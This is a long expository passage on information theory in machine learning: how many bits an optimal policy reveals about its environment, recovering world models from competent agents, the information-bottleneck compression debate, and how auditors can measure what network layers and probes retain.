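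The observer knows the states, the actions and the reward for being in each state, but not the transition probabilities. The prior is uniform, meaning every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. The rewards can take any values, as long as they are not all the same.

The agent's policy Π is a table with one action for each state. It has no memory and never acts at random. There are mⁿ such tables, and the optimal one is the table that earns the most expected reward in the environment at hand. The theorem is

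I(X;Π) = n log₂ m bits

With 20 states and 5 actions, that is 46.4 bits.

### The proof

Suppose that almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, and that each of the mⁿ policies is optimal in an equal share of the environments. Learning the optimal policy then narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ of their original volume. Under a uniform prior, this lowers the differential entropy by log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits. The proof must establish both assumptions.

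Harwood and colleagues show that the optimal policy is unique except on a set of transition probabilities with no volume, in the way that a curve on a page has no area. The difference between the rewards that two policies earn is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, a class that includes polynomials. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so it is enough to find one environment where the two policies earn different rewards. Two different policies must disagree in some state. Harwood and colleagues construct an environment where the first policy's action in that state leads to the state with the highest reward, and every other combination of state and action leads to a random state. The first policy earns more there, so the two policies tie only on a set with no volume. There are finitely many pairs of policies, so the set of all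 ties also has no volume.

Swapping action labels shows that each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Suppose policy π is best in some environment, and let π′ be any other policy. In every state where π and π′ take different actions, we swap the transition probabilities of those two actions. In the new environment, π′ moves between states as π did in the old one and earns the same reward. Every other policy also has a counterpart that does as well as it did before, so π′ is now best. The swap only reorders the transition probabilities, so it preserves volume, and a second swap restores the original environment. The environments where π is best therefore have the same total volume as those where π′ is best.

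The swapping argument works for any goal that depends on the policy only through the probabilities of moving from state to state. It fails if one action uses more fuel than another and the reward counts fuel, because then the swap changes the reward.

The theorem covers three ways of summing the reward r(Sₜ) over time:

| Method | Quantity to maximise | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted | Σ γᵗ E[r(Sₜ)] over all future steps, with 0 < γ < 1 | none |
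| Fixed number of steps | Σ γᵗ E[r(Sₜ)] over T steps, with 0 < γ ≤ 1 | T > 1, or every state is a possible start |
| Long-run average | limit of (1/T) Σ E[r(Sₜ)] as T grows | none |

Harwood and colleagues prove separately for each method that f is analytic and not zero everywhere. With a fixed number of steps, f is a polynomial in the transition probabilities. The discounted sum is a geometric series of matrices, which equals a ratio of polynomials. For the long-run average, they exclude environments with a transition probability of exactly zero, which have no volume. In the rest, the proportion of time spent in each state converges to a ratio of polynomials, whatever the starting state.

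The extra condition excludes cases where part of the table has no effect on the reward. For example, if an agent always starts in the same state and takes only one step, only its action in that state matters, and the policy reveals log₂ m bits. With a fixed number of steps and three or more states, the best action can also depend on how many steps remain. The theorem compares only tables that stay the same throughout, so an agent that changes its table as the steps run out could earn more and reveal more.

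An appendix to the paper contains the ingredients of a shorter calculation. Since ties have no volume, the environment determines the optimal policy, and H(Π|X) is zero. Therefore

I(X;Π) = H(Π) − H(Π|X) = H(Π)

For every prior that gives ties zero probability, the information equals the observer's initial uncertainty about which policy is best. There are mⁿ policies, so the maximum is n log₂ m bits. The uniform prior reaches this maximum, and so does any other prior that treats the actions alike. For example, the optimal policy reveals n log₂ m bits even to an observer who is sure that most actions have nearly certain outcomes but has no idea which action does what.

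### Two states and two actions

Suppose an environment has two states, Home and Away, and only Home carries a reward. The table gives the probability that the next state is Home in one such environment:

| Current state | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Away | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The best policy takes action 1 at Home and action 2 when Away, and in the long run it spends 75% of its time at Home. The other three policies spend 67%, 46% and 36% of their time there. With two states, the best action is always the one more likely to lead to Home, whichever of the three ways the reward is summed.

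An observer who sees the best policy learns which action is more likely to lead to Home from each state. Before that, the two actions were equally likely to be the better one in each state, so the policy reveals 1 bit per state and 2 bits in total, as the theorem requires.

The policy does not show how large the probabilities are. It would be the same if they were 0.51 and 0.50 instead of 0.8 and 0.3. Under the uniform prior, the size of the gap between the two probabilities is independent of which action is better, so the policy reveals 0 bits about the gap. It does change what the observer expects each probability to be, because the higher of two random probabilities is usually above one half. The expected value rises from 1/2 to 2/3 for the action the policy takes and falls to 1/3 for the other, but every value between 0 and 1 remains possible for both.

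### Changing what the observer knows

The 2 bits depend on the observer's ignorance about the environment, and on the observer's knowledge of the agent.

| Assumption | Information about the environment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior, known reward, optimal agent | 2 |
| Observer is already 90% sure of the better action in each state, independently | 0.94 |
| Observer doesn't know which state is rewarded | 1 |
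| Both of the above | 0.68 |
| Uniform prior and known reward, but a 50% chance that the agent picked its policy at random | 0.45 |

An observer who is 90% sure of the best action in each of the two states has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about each, so the optimal policy reveals 0.94 bits on average. The policy the observer expects has a probability of 81% and reveals only 0.30 bits. The policy that contradicts the observer in both states has a probability of 1% and reveals 6.6 bits. Under the uniform prior, all four policies are equally informative.

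Suppose instead that the observer doesn't know which action does what, and thinks either state could be the rewarded one. All four policies are still equally likely, so H(Π) is 2 bits. But H(Π|X) is now 1 bit, because in any given environment an agent rewarded for being Away does the opposite of one rewarded for being Home. The policy therefore reveals 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the environment. This is another case of XOR. The agent's action in one state reveals nothing by itself, and the two actions together show only whether the same action is the better way Home from both states. An observer who already knew the environment would also learn 1 bit from the policy, but about the agent's goal.

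The last row shows how much the mutual information depends on the agent's competence. If there is an even chance that the agent picks its policy at random, it picks the best policy with probability 0.625 and each of the others with probability 0.125. H(Π|X) is then 1.55 bits, so the mutual information is only 0.45 bits.

Ties also matter more in practice than in the theorem. In a maze, two actions may both push the agent against a wall and leave it where it was. Suppose the two actions have identical effects with probability 1/2, independently in each state. If the agent breaks ties at random, its policy reveals 1 bit instead of 2. If the agent always takes action 1 in a tie and the observer knows this, the policy reveals 1.62 bits, because action 2 then shows that the two actions have different effects.

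### Agents outside the theorem

The theorem applies to optimal, deterministic, memoryless policies in fully observed environments. Harwood and colleagues list relaxing each of these conditions as future work. Simple arguments show what to expect in some cases.

If an agent sometimes takes the wrong action, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound. Suppose that, across environments, the agent's action differs from the optimal one in a fraction ε of states. Under the uniform prior, its policy reveals at least

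n [log₂ m − h(ε) − ε log₂(m − 1)] bits

where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With 20 states, 5 actions and errors in 10% of states, that is 33 bits, compared with 46.4 for an optimal policy. This doesn't settle the question that Harwood and colleagues pose, which is about an agent whose reward is within some margin of the best. Such an agent could take the wrong action in many states if the actions there are nearly equal.

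Randomness can make a policy reveal more about its environment. Some agents take better actions more often, but not always, and how often depends on how much better those actions are. An observer who knows the exact frequencies can work out the differences in value between the actions, which an optimal policy does not reveal.

Memory can have the opposite effect. An agent with memory can explore for a while, work out the transition probabilities and then act on them. Any reward lost while exploring has no effect on the long-run average, so one learning rule can be optimal by that standard in almost every environment. Knowing that an agent follows this rule then reveals 0 bits about the environment it is in, although the agent's memory will contain a lot of information about that environment once it has explored.

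In a partially observed environment, some states look the same to the agent, so a memoryless policy's table has one entry for each distinguishable observation. With k such observations and m actions, the policy can reveal at most k log₂ m bits about the environment.

### Recovering the transition probabilities

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) extract much more from an agent because they can give it new goals. Their environments are also finite and fully observed, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent is deterministic but may use memory. For every goal up to a certain complexity, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is called the failure rate.

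To find the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′, the auditor sets a goal that works like a bet on N attempts. The agent succeeds if it starts with action a and at most k of the attempts lead to s′, or if it starts with another action b and more than k do. After that first action, it must make all N attempts, returning to s each time. The agent therefore has to choose its side of the bet before it can learn anything from the attempts.

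A competent agent takes the side that is more likely to win. The auditor raises k from 0 to N and notes the value k* at which the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k". For an optimal agent, k* is the median number of successes, which is close to pN. The auditor then estimates p as (k* − ½)/N.

Suppose p is 0.3 and N is 10. The chance of at most two successes is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. An optimal agent switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.25. If δ is 0.5, the agent can switch at any k from 2 to 4 and still meet the standard, so the estimate can range from 0.15 to 0.35.

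In general, Richens and colleagues prove that a policy determines p to within

√[ p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ]

The paper states the bound in terms of goal depth, the number of subgoals in the sequence, which is 2N + 1 here. With 100 attempts, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.048. To guarantee an error of 0.01 when p is 0.5, the bound requires 2,500 attempts even for an optimal agent. The bound is loose in that case because an optimal agent's switching point gives an error of roughly 1/N.

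The answers reveal far more about the environment than a policy for one reward does. With 100 attempts there are 101 possible switching points, so under a uniform prior the switching point for each probability provides about 6.7 bits of information about it. The environment with Home and Away has four free probabilities, so an optimal agent's answers reveal about 27 bits, compared with 2 bits from its policy for reaching Home.

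The guarantee is weak for rare events. If p is 0.001 and N is 100, the error bound is 0.003, three times the probability. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can meet the standard without having learned about unlikely transitions, so an auditor can't assume that a competent agent's behaviour encodes the chance of a rare accident.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. The average errors in the recovered probabilities were:

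| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, yet the method still worked. Increasing the goal depth beyond 100 barely helped, probably because the agents' own estimates of the probabilities were no more accurate. With 10,000 steps, an agent tries each combination of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a one-in-five chance from 100 tries gives an average error of 0.032, almost exactly what the method achieved. But these agents planned with an explicit model of the environment, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model. It does not test whether agents without an explicit model acquire an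 implicit one.

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal at every one-step goal need not encode any bound on any single transition probability. This is consistent with Harwood and colleagues' finding of n log₂ m bits, even for a one-step reward, when every state is a possible start. The theorem concerns guaranteed bounds, while the n log₂ m result measures average information. For example, the policy for Home and Away shows which of two probabilities is larger. This gives 1 bit per state on average but guarantees no bound on either value.

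### Later extensions

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when agents act at random or see only part of the environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to both cases. For agents that act at random, the failure rate must be below 1/2, because an agent that chooses its side of every bet by coin toss wins half the time, which is at least half of the best possible rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. With 100 attempts, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error bound for such agents is 0.074, compared with 0.048 for deterministic ones. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent only at goals that offer a choice between two sequences of subgoals, a much smaller set than all goals of a given depth.

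*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the test goals, which is closer to what an auditor can measure. The paper finds that in partially observed environments, as in the example of Home and Away, an agent's choices can reveal the order of probabilities without revealing their size. Even an agent that always makes the better bet on whether an event will happen shows only whether the event's probability is above or below one half. An auditor can estimate the probability more closely by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average shortfall of δ̄ from the best possible success rate, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and a perfect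 agent, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05. An average shortfall of only 1% raises this limit to 0.15.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that an agent is equally competent at all goals. They prove that a deterministic, memoryless agent that is not optimal cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed level as goals get deeper. This weakens the result of Richens and colleagues less than it may seem, because they assume competence only up to a fixed depth, allow agents to have memory, and use only a small set of goals for each transition in their proof. But competence varies across an environment, and a single failure rate for the whole environment does not show that variation.

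Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. For 100 attempts, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, their guaranteed error is 0.032, which is better than the 0.048 above. The advantage disappears with more attempts, because part of their bound depends only on δ. At 10,000 attempts their bound is still 0.026, while that of Richens and colleagues falls to 0.005. The algorithm of Lu and colleagues also needs the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a familiar environment but can't be used to explore an unfamiliar one.

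### From a policy to a world model

Researchers often say an agent has a world model if it contains something it could use to predict the effects of its actions. Harwood and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimality requires. Like the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, their result links success to information, but it applies to reward over many steps.

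The data processing inequality supports part of this reading. Suppose training produces the optimal policy in whatever environment it faces. Training can adapt the policy to the environment only by changing the agent's internals, such as its weights. Those internals must therefore have at least n log₂ m bits of mutual information with the environment.

The argument is about the training process, so it doesn't apply to an agent that is optimal by luck. A device that always takes action 1 is optimal in a quarter of the environments with two states and two actions. Someone who learns that it is optimal in a particular environment gains 2 bits about that environment, but nothing inside the device depends on where it is. The same is true if an engineer tries random policies and keeps the one that works, since the information then comes from the engineer's tests.

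Even when the agent contains the information, that information need not take the form of a model. A lookup table with one action per state meets the bound exactly. For 20 states and 5 actions, the table fits in 47 bits, while the environment has 1,900 free numbers, and nobody could use the table to predict the next state. Harwood and colleagues acknowledge that the result "makes no claims about the form or implementation" of a world model. The number of bits doesn't measure competence either. A policy that earns the least possible reward also reveals n log₂ m bits, because minimising a reward is the same as maximising its negative.

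Richens and colleagues raise a similar objection to an older result, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They note that the "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state. Their own result is more convincing because anyone can use the recovered probabilities to simulate the environment. But a lookup table with an entry for every goal could also satisfy it. They say their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

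To tell a table from a model, an auditor can change the reward. An agent with only a table for the old reward will keep acting as before, while an agent with a usable model can work out a new policy without further training. Success on many new rewards is evidence of a model, though failure may only mean that the agent plans badly.

An agent's size can also help rule out a lookup table. With a trillion states and two actions, an optimal policy under the uniform prior contains a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes. For most environments of that kind, no agent that fits in one gigabyte could be optimal. If such an agent does well in a real environment with that many states, the environment must have regularities that allow a much shorter description of a good policy, such as similar states sharing the same best action.

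## Measuring how much of its input a network layer keeps

An auditor who can look inside a neural network may want to know how much of the input each layer keeps. For example, an outsider who obtains the activations of a layer that processes medical scans may learn much more about the patient if the layer keeps the whole scan than if it keeps only the diagnosis. The natural measure is I(X;T), the mutual information between the input X and the layer's activations T. In most ordinary networks, however, I(X;T) is either infinite or constant. Researchers have argued since 2017 about how it changes during training, and many of the changes they plotted came from their estimators.

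### The information plane

The argument grew out of the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999 for compressing one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. If Y is the label that a network should predict, the best summary T of the input minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β is the number of bits about the input that one bit about the label is worth. Ideally, T keeps everything the input reveals about the label and nothing else. For clear images of ten equally common digits, that is 3.32 bits, however many pixels the images have.

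Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that the layers of a deep network act as a series of such summaries. They proposed plotting each layer in the information plane, a chart with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical one. Each layer gives one point per epoch (a full pass through the training data), so it traces a path during training. By the data processing inequality, no layer can lie to the right of an earlier layer or above it.

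Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, drew these paths for a small task. The input was 12 bits, with all 4,096 patterns equally likely, and the label was a yes-or-no answer that the input almost completely determined. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Each hidden neuron added up its weighted inputs and applied tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To get a finite value for I(X;T), Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with its bin number. They repeated the experiment with 50 networks that had different starting weights and training samples.

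The paths had two phases. In the fitting phase, which lasted a few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. In the compression phase, which took up most of the remaining thousands of epochs, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. They believed that compression largely explains why deep networks generalize, or do well on examples they were not trained on. However, when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label. They wrote that the two phases should be checked on larger problems.

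### Why the true value does not move

An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. If the input is continuous and the neurons use tanh, the mutual information I(X;T) between the input X and a layer's activations T is infinite, for the same reason that an exact copy of a continuous variable shares infinitely many bits with the original.

With 4,096 possible inputs, I(X;T) cannot exceed 12 bits, and it falls below 12 only if two inputs produce exactly the same activations. For almost any choice of weights, no two inputs produce the same sums throughout a layer, and because tanh is strictly increasing, it never maps two different sums to the same output. The activations therefore identify the input exactly, and I(X;T) is 12 bits before, during and after training. Even a layer of two neurons can hold all 12 bits, because activations can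 differ by tiny amounts and still identify the input.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, recalculated the estimates for this network with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves flattened out at 8.3 nats (12 bits). Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, used bins as small as the computer's precision allowed. The estimate for most layers then stayed at 12 bits throughout training. The estimate fell only in the smallest layers near the end of training, when some outputs were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded them to the same number.

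A model with a single neuron, also from Saxe and colleagues, shows how binning creates the appearance of compression. Let X be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, let the neuron output tanh(wX), and sort the output into 30 equal bins. The input determines the bin, so the mutual information between them is simply the entropy of the bin number:

| Weight w | Outputs in the two end bins | Estimate (bits) |
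|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.64 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.88 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.04 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.15 |

With a small weight, the outputs fall into a few bins around zero. At w = 1 they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, and the estimate is close to its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. Larger weights push the outputs towards −1 and 1, until the bin number reveals little more than the sign of X. But the neuron loses no information at any of these weights, because inverting tanh and dividing by w recovers X from the exact output. The true mutual information is therefore infinite in every row. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the estimate rises and then falls.

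When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bin edges evenly in wX instead of in tanh(wX), which made the bins narrower near −1 and 1, the estimate kept rising as the weight grew. With these bins, most layers of the full 12-bit network no longer showed any compression.

Binned estimates can violate the data processing inequality, because the network passes exact activations, not bin numbers, from one layer to the next. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) describes a network in which a layer of 2 neurons feeds a layer of 12. The later layer had the higher estimate throughout training because 12 neurons have more possible combinations of bins than 2.

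### The dispute over compression

Saxe and colleagues tested the 2017 claims by replacing tanh with ReLU, a more common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. They used 100 bins between the lowest and highest activations across all of training. In the ReLU layers, the estimate of I(X;T) only rose, and the network still did well on new examples. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, using an estimator that adds noise instead of binning.

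They also found that compression didn't depend on randomness in training, since networks trained on all the examples at once, without random batches, compressed just as much. The original explanation also had a gap, because random drift in the weights creates uncertainty about which weights a training run will produce, while I(X;T) concerns uncertainty about the input to one network whose weights are fixed. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed while they overfitted, and networks with purely linear neurons didn't compress, whether they generalized well or badly.

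Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the paper's public review. According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), they accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and produced a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried more estimators, including KSG, and again found no compression with ReLU.

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, offered a more specific defence. The largest activation in a ReLU network can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs, so using a single set of bins throughout training can put almost all of a layer's activations into the lowest bin. They set new bin edges for every layer and epoch so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values. Some ReLU networks then compressed and others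 did not, depending on their starting weights, and the average over 50 networks hardly changed. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, produced strong compression. Only compression in the output layer correlated with higher accuracy.

Adaptive bins address the complaint about scale, but they don't bring the estimate closer to the true I(X;T), which is still infinite for continuous inputs. An estimate from adaptive bins depends on how the activations are arranged relative to one another, whereas one from fixed bins also depends on their overall size. This is why Geiger argues that two information planes can contradict each other only if they come from the same estimator. Of the 20 studies in his review, six found compression, five did not and nine had mixed results. Six rejected a causal link between compression and generalization.

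### What the binned estimates measure

Goldfeld and colleagues explained what the estimates had been measuring. They built networks that add a little Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron's output during both training and use, so that I(X;T) is finite and can change. The noise blurs activations that lie close together, so I(X;T) measures how well an observer can tell the inputs apart.

Their smallest example has one tanh neuron and four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. The neuron learns to separate 3 from the rest. At first the weight is zero, so all four outputs coincide and reveal nothing about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and if the noise is small enough to distinguish all four, I(X;T) is 2 bits. The outputs for −3, −1 and 1 then approach the lower limit of tanh and merge one after the other. I(X;T) falls to 1.5 bits after the first merger and to 0.81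 bits, the entropy of a 75/25 split, after the second. The information is lost entirely because inputs with the same label cluster together.

The same thing happened in a noisy version of the 12-bit network. I(X;T) rose as the activations spread out and fell as they clustered, and binned estimates followed the same pattern. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments on deterministic networks had measured clustering, which is a real change in the network but not a loss of information in Shannon's sense. Clustering can still matter to an auditor, because clustered activations are harder to tell apart when read imprecisely.

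Clustering was not necessary for good performance. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a constraint on the weights that kept the neurons away from the limits of tanh, the compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%.

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided adding noise or binning activations afterward by training networks in which each neuron's output was rounded to one of 256 values (8 bits) before being passed to the next layer. On the 12-bit task, they could run all 4,096 inputs through the network and calculate I(X;T) exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the earlier ones stayed nearly constant. With ReLU, no hidden layer compressed. So some of the compression reported in 2017 can be a real loss of information, at least in networks with rounded activations, but Saxe and colleagues were right that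 it doesn't happen in every network.

With the exact method, Lorenzen and colleagues saw slight compression on MNIST in a network with a layer of only two neurons, which limited its accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks were more than 95% accurate, but nearly all of their layers produced a different pattern of activations for every image, so I(X;T) was constant again.

### Binary networks

The most careful measurements so far come from Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*. In their networks, each neuron in the fully connected hidden layers outputs only 0 or 1. A layer of d such neurons has 2^d possible patterns, so its entropy is at most d bits. Because the input determines the pattern, H(T|X) is zero and

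I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T)

An auditor therefore only needs a plug-in estimate of the entropy of the patterns.

Counting tends to underestimate entropy because a finite sample of inputs misses some of the patterns, so the sample must be large. Nothnagel and Geiger use a rule from statistical theory that the number of samples N should be at least about (k/log₂ k)², where k is the number of possible patterns. For ten neurons, k is 1,024 and the rule requires about 10,500 samples, roughly the size of the usual test sets. The 12-bit task has about 800 validation inputs, which is enough for at most seven neurons.

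If a layer is too wide, nearly every input in the sample produces a pattern of its own, and the estimate saturates at log₂ N, just as it does with bins that are too narrow. The following averages are for 10,000 samples from a layer whose neurons are independent and equally often 0 and 1:

| Neurons | True entropy (bits) | Average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.93 |
| 12 | 12 | 11.67 |
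| 14 | 14 | 12.75 |
| 16 | 16 | 13.14 |
| 20 | 20 | 13.28 |

The ceiling is 13.29 bits. A layer in the last row could lose several bits during training without any visible change in the estimate.

This undermines some earlier work that had seemed safe because its activations were discrete. One study of binary networks used 60,000 images with layers of 20 neurons, which have about a million possible patterns. For a layer of eight neurons with 8-bit activations, as in the MNIST network of Lorenzen and colleagues, the rule requires about 10³⁵ samples. A layer that uses only a few patterns needs far fewer samples, but nobody knows in advance whether a layer does. The criticism doesn't affect the exact results on the 12-bit task, because the 4,096 input patterns are the whole population. Nothnagel and Geiger could also have avoided estimation on that task, but they used only the validation patterns.

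They trained 375 networks for 3,000 epochs each, with three runs of each of 125 set-ups. They used the 12-bit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They varied the architecture and the strength of weight decay, and almost all the layers they measured had ten neurons or fewer. They measured compression as the drop from a layer's highest I(X;T) to its average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the highest value.

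All the set-ups showed some compression, and in a large majority the drop was at least 25%. In one MNIST network with 96.8% accuracy, the last hidden layer ended only slightly above 3.32 bits, which suggests that its patterns had mostly collapsed into one per digit. But these results do not confirm the two phases described in 2017. In the paths that Nothnagel and Geiger show in detail, I(X;T) was highest in the first epoch, because random starting weights give binary neurons varied patterns. The binned estimates for tanh networks began low because small starting weights put all the activations into a few central bins. The measure also counts any fall from the maximum as compression, even if I(X;T) is rising again at the end.

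To test the link with generalization, Nothnagel and Geiger calculated rank correlations between a layer's final I(X;T) and the network's accuracy on the validation data. If compression helped, the correlations would be negative. They reported 19, each for one layer in one group of set-ups:

| Relation between final I(X;T) and accuracy | Number of correlations | Strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Less information, higher accuracy | 4 | −0.76 |
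| More information, higher accuracy | 12 | 0.86 |
| Not statistically significant | 3 | – |

The 19 correlations aren't independent, since some come from different layers of the same networks. Two also concern layers too wide for the sample. Even so, the correlations are hard to reconcile with a general benefit from compression. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information because it discards irrelevant detail or because the network has failed to learn the task. In some groups accuracy rose and then fell as weight decay increased, so the sign of the correlation depended partly on the range of settings they tried.

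The estimates of I(T;Y) on the vertical axis need more caution than the study gives them. For ten neurons and ten classes, the estimate requires filling a table of 10,240 cells from 10,000 images. If all the patterns were equally common and unrelated to the label, the true value would be 0, but the estimate would average about 0.8 bits. The error shrinks as the layer produces fewer distinct patterns, so it matters most early in training, when it can hide part of the fitting phase.

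The plane can still help identify layers that may be redundant. In a small network trained on FashionMNIST, the last hidden layer ended with nearly the same I(X;T) as the layer before it. In a deterministic network, a layer can match the previous layer's I(X;T) only if it maps each of that layer's patterns to a different pattern. The last layer was therefore close to a relabelling of the previous one and may have been redundant.

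### Options for an auditor

An auditor who wants a finite and meaningful figure can add noise to the activations. The figure then measures how much someone who reads the activations with limited precision could learn about the input. It depends heavily on the amount of noise. If a neuron's activations are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the noisy activations share 3.33 bits with the input. Halving the noise's standard deviation raises this to 4.32 bits. For 100 independent neurons, the same halving adds about 100 bits in total.

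The scale of the activations matters just as much. Saxe and colleagues point out that multiplying the weights into a linear layer by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. With noise of standard deviation 1, however, the measured information in a single neuron could rise from 0.5 to 3.33 bits. The auditor should therefore match the noise to something real, such as the precision with which an attacker could read the activations, and report results for several noise levels. If the noise is part of the network itself, the figure describes how the network actually operates. Goldfeld and colleagues found that small amounts of such noise did little harm to accuracy. An MNIST network made 50 errors without noise, 51 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 2,200 with 0.5. Estimation still requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number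 of neurons. For one five-layer plot, their theorem required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error below about 10% of the plot's scale. They used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

Quantization, which restricts activations to a fixed set of values, is the better choice if the network already runs that way, as many do on phones, because I(X;T) then depends on the system and not on the auditor's bins. To check for saturation, the auditor should compare the estimate with log₂ N and repeat it on half the inputs. A saturated estimate drops by 1 bit, for example from 13.3 to 12.3 when the sample shrinks from 10,000 to 5,000. Saturation still shows that almost every sampled input produces a different set of activations in the layer. In an MNIST network that Goldfeld and colleagues examined, this was true of every layer at every stage of training, even when they reduced each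 activation to one of two values.

An auditor seldom cares about every bit of the input, so it is often better to measure a layer's information about a specific feature. If the concern is whether the layer still carries a patient's sex, for example, the auditor should measure its information about sex. The layer's total information about the input can hide changes in the part that matters. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, 70 of which were irrelevant to the task. With noise added for the measurement, the layer's information about those 70 rose at first and then fell, but its information about the other 30 grew, and the total showed no compression.

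An auditor who wants to know whether someone could reconstruct a layer's input can try to reconstruct it. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) did this for nine image-recognition networks. For each convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct each patch from the filters' outputs for that patch. They used 40,000 patches for training and 8,000 for testing. The score is the fraction of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers, so 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than guessing the average patch.

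In seven of the nine networks, the score fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. To find out how much of this drop was due to training, Spiridonov and colleagues repeated the test with random weights in each layer. Compared with random weights, the trained weights changed the score by only −0.10 to +0.04 on average, depending on the network. The loss occurred mainly because layers had too few outputs to represent the variation in their inputs. Without the random-weight test, an auditor might have attributed to training a loss that the architecture would have caused anyway.

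The score measures usable information, not mutual information, and it describes a layer's input rather than the original image. It is only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover, since larger decoders did better on layers that had to compress their input. It also gives most weight to whatever varies most, so a decoder could reproduce nearly all the variance in a scan and miss a small scar, or score badly overall and still recover the detail that identifies the patient.

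## Testing whether a representation carries a given attribute

A reconstruction score covers a layer's whole input, so it can miss the one attribute an auditor cares about, such as a patient's sex. To test for a single attribute Y, the auditor can train a probe, a small model that predicts Y from a representation T. A successful probe proves that T carries information about Y, and its loss gives a lower bound on how much. T may still carry that information when a probe fails, because the probe may be unable to extract it.

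### From a probe's loss to a lower bound

Given a representation t, the probe assigns a probability q(y|t) to each value y of the attribute. Its loss is the average of log₂(1/q(y|t)) for the true values, which is a cross-entropy. The expected loss on new cases exceeds the conditional entropy H(Y|T) by the average KL divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones:

loss = H(Y|T) + average of D(p(y|t)‖q(y|t))

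The divergence is never negative, so the expected loss is at least H(Y|T). Putting the loss in place of H(Y|T) in the definition of mutual information therefore gives a lower bound:

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − loss

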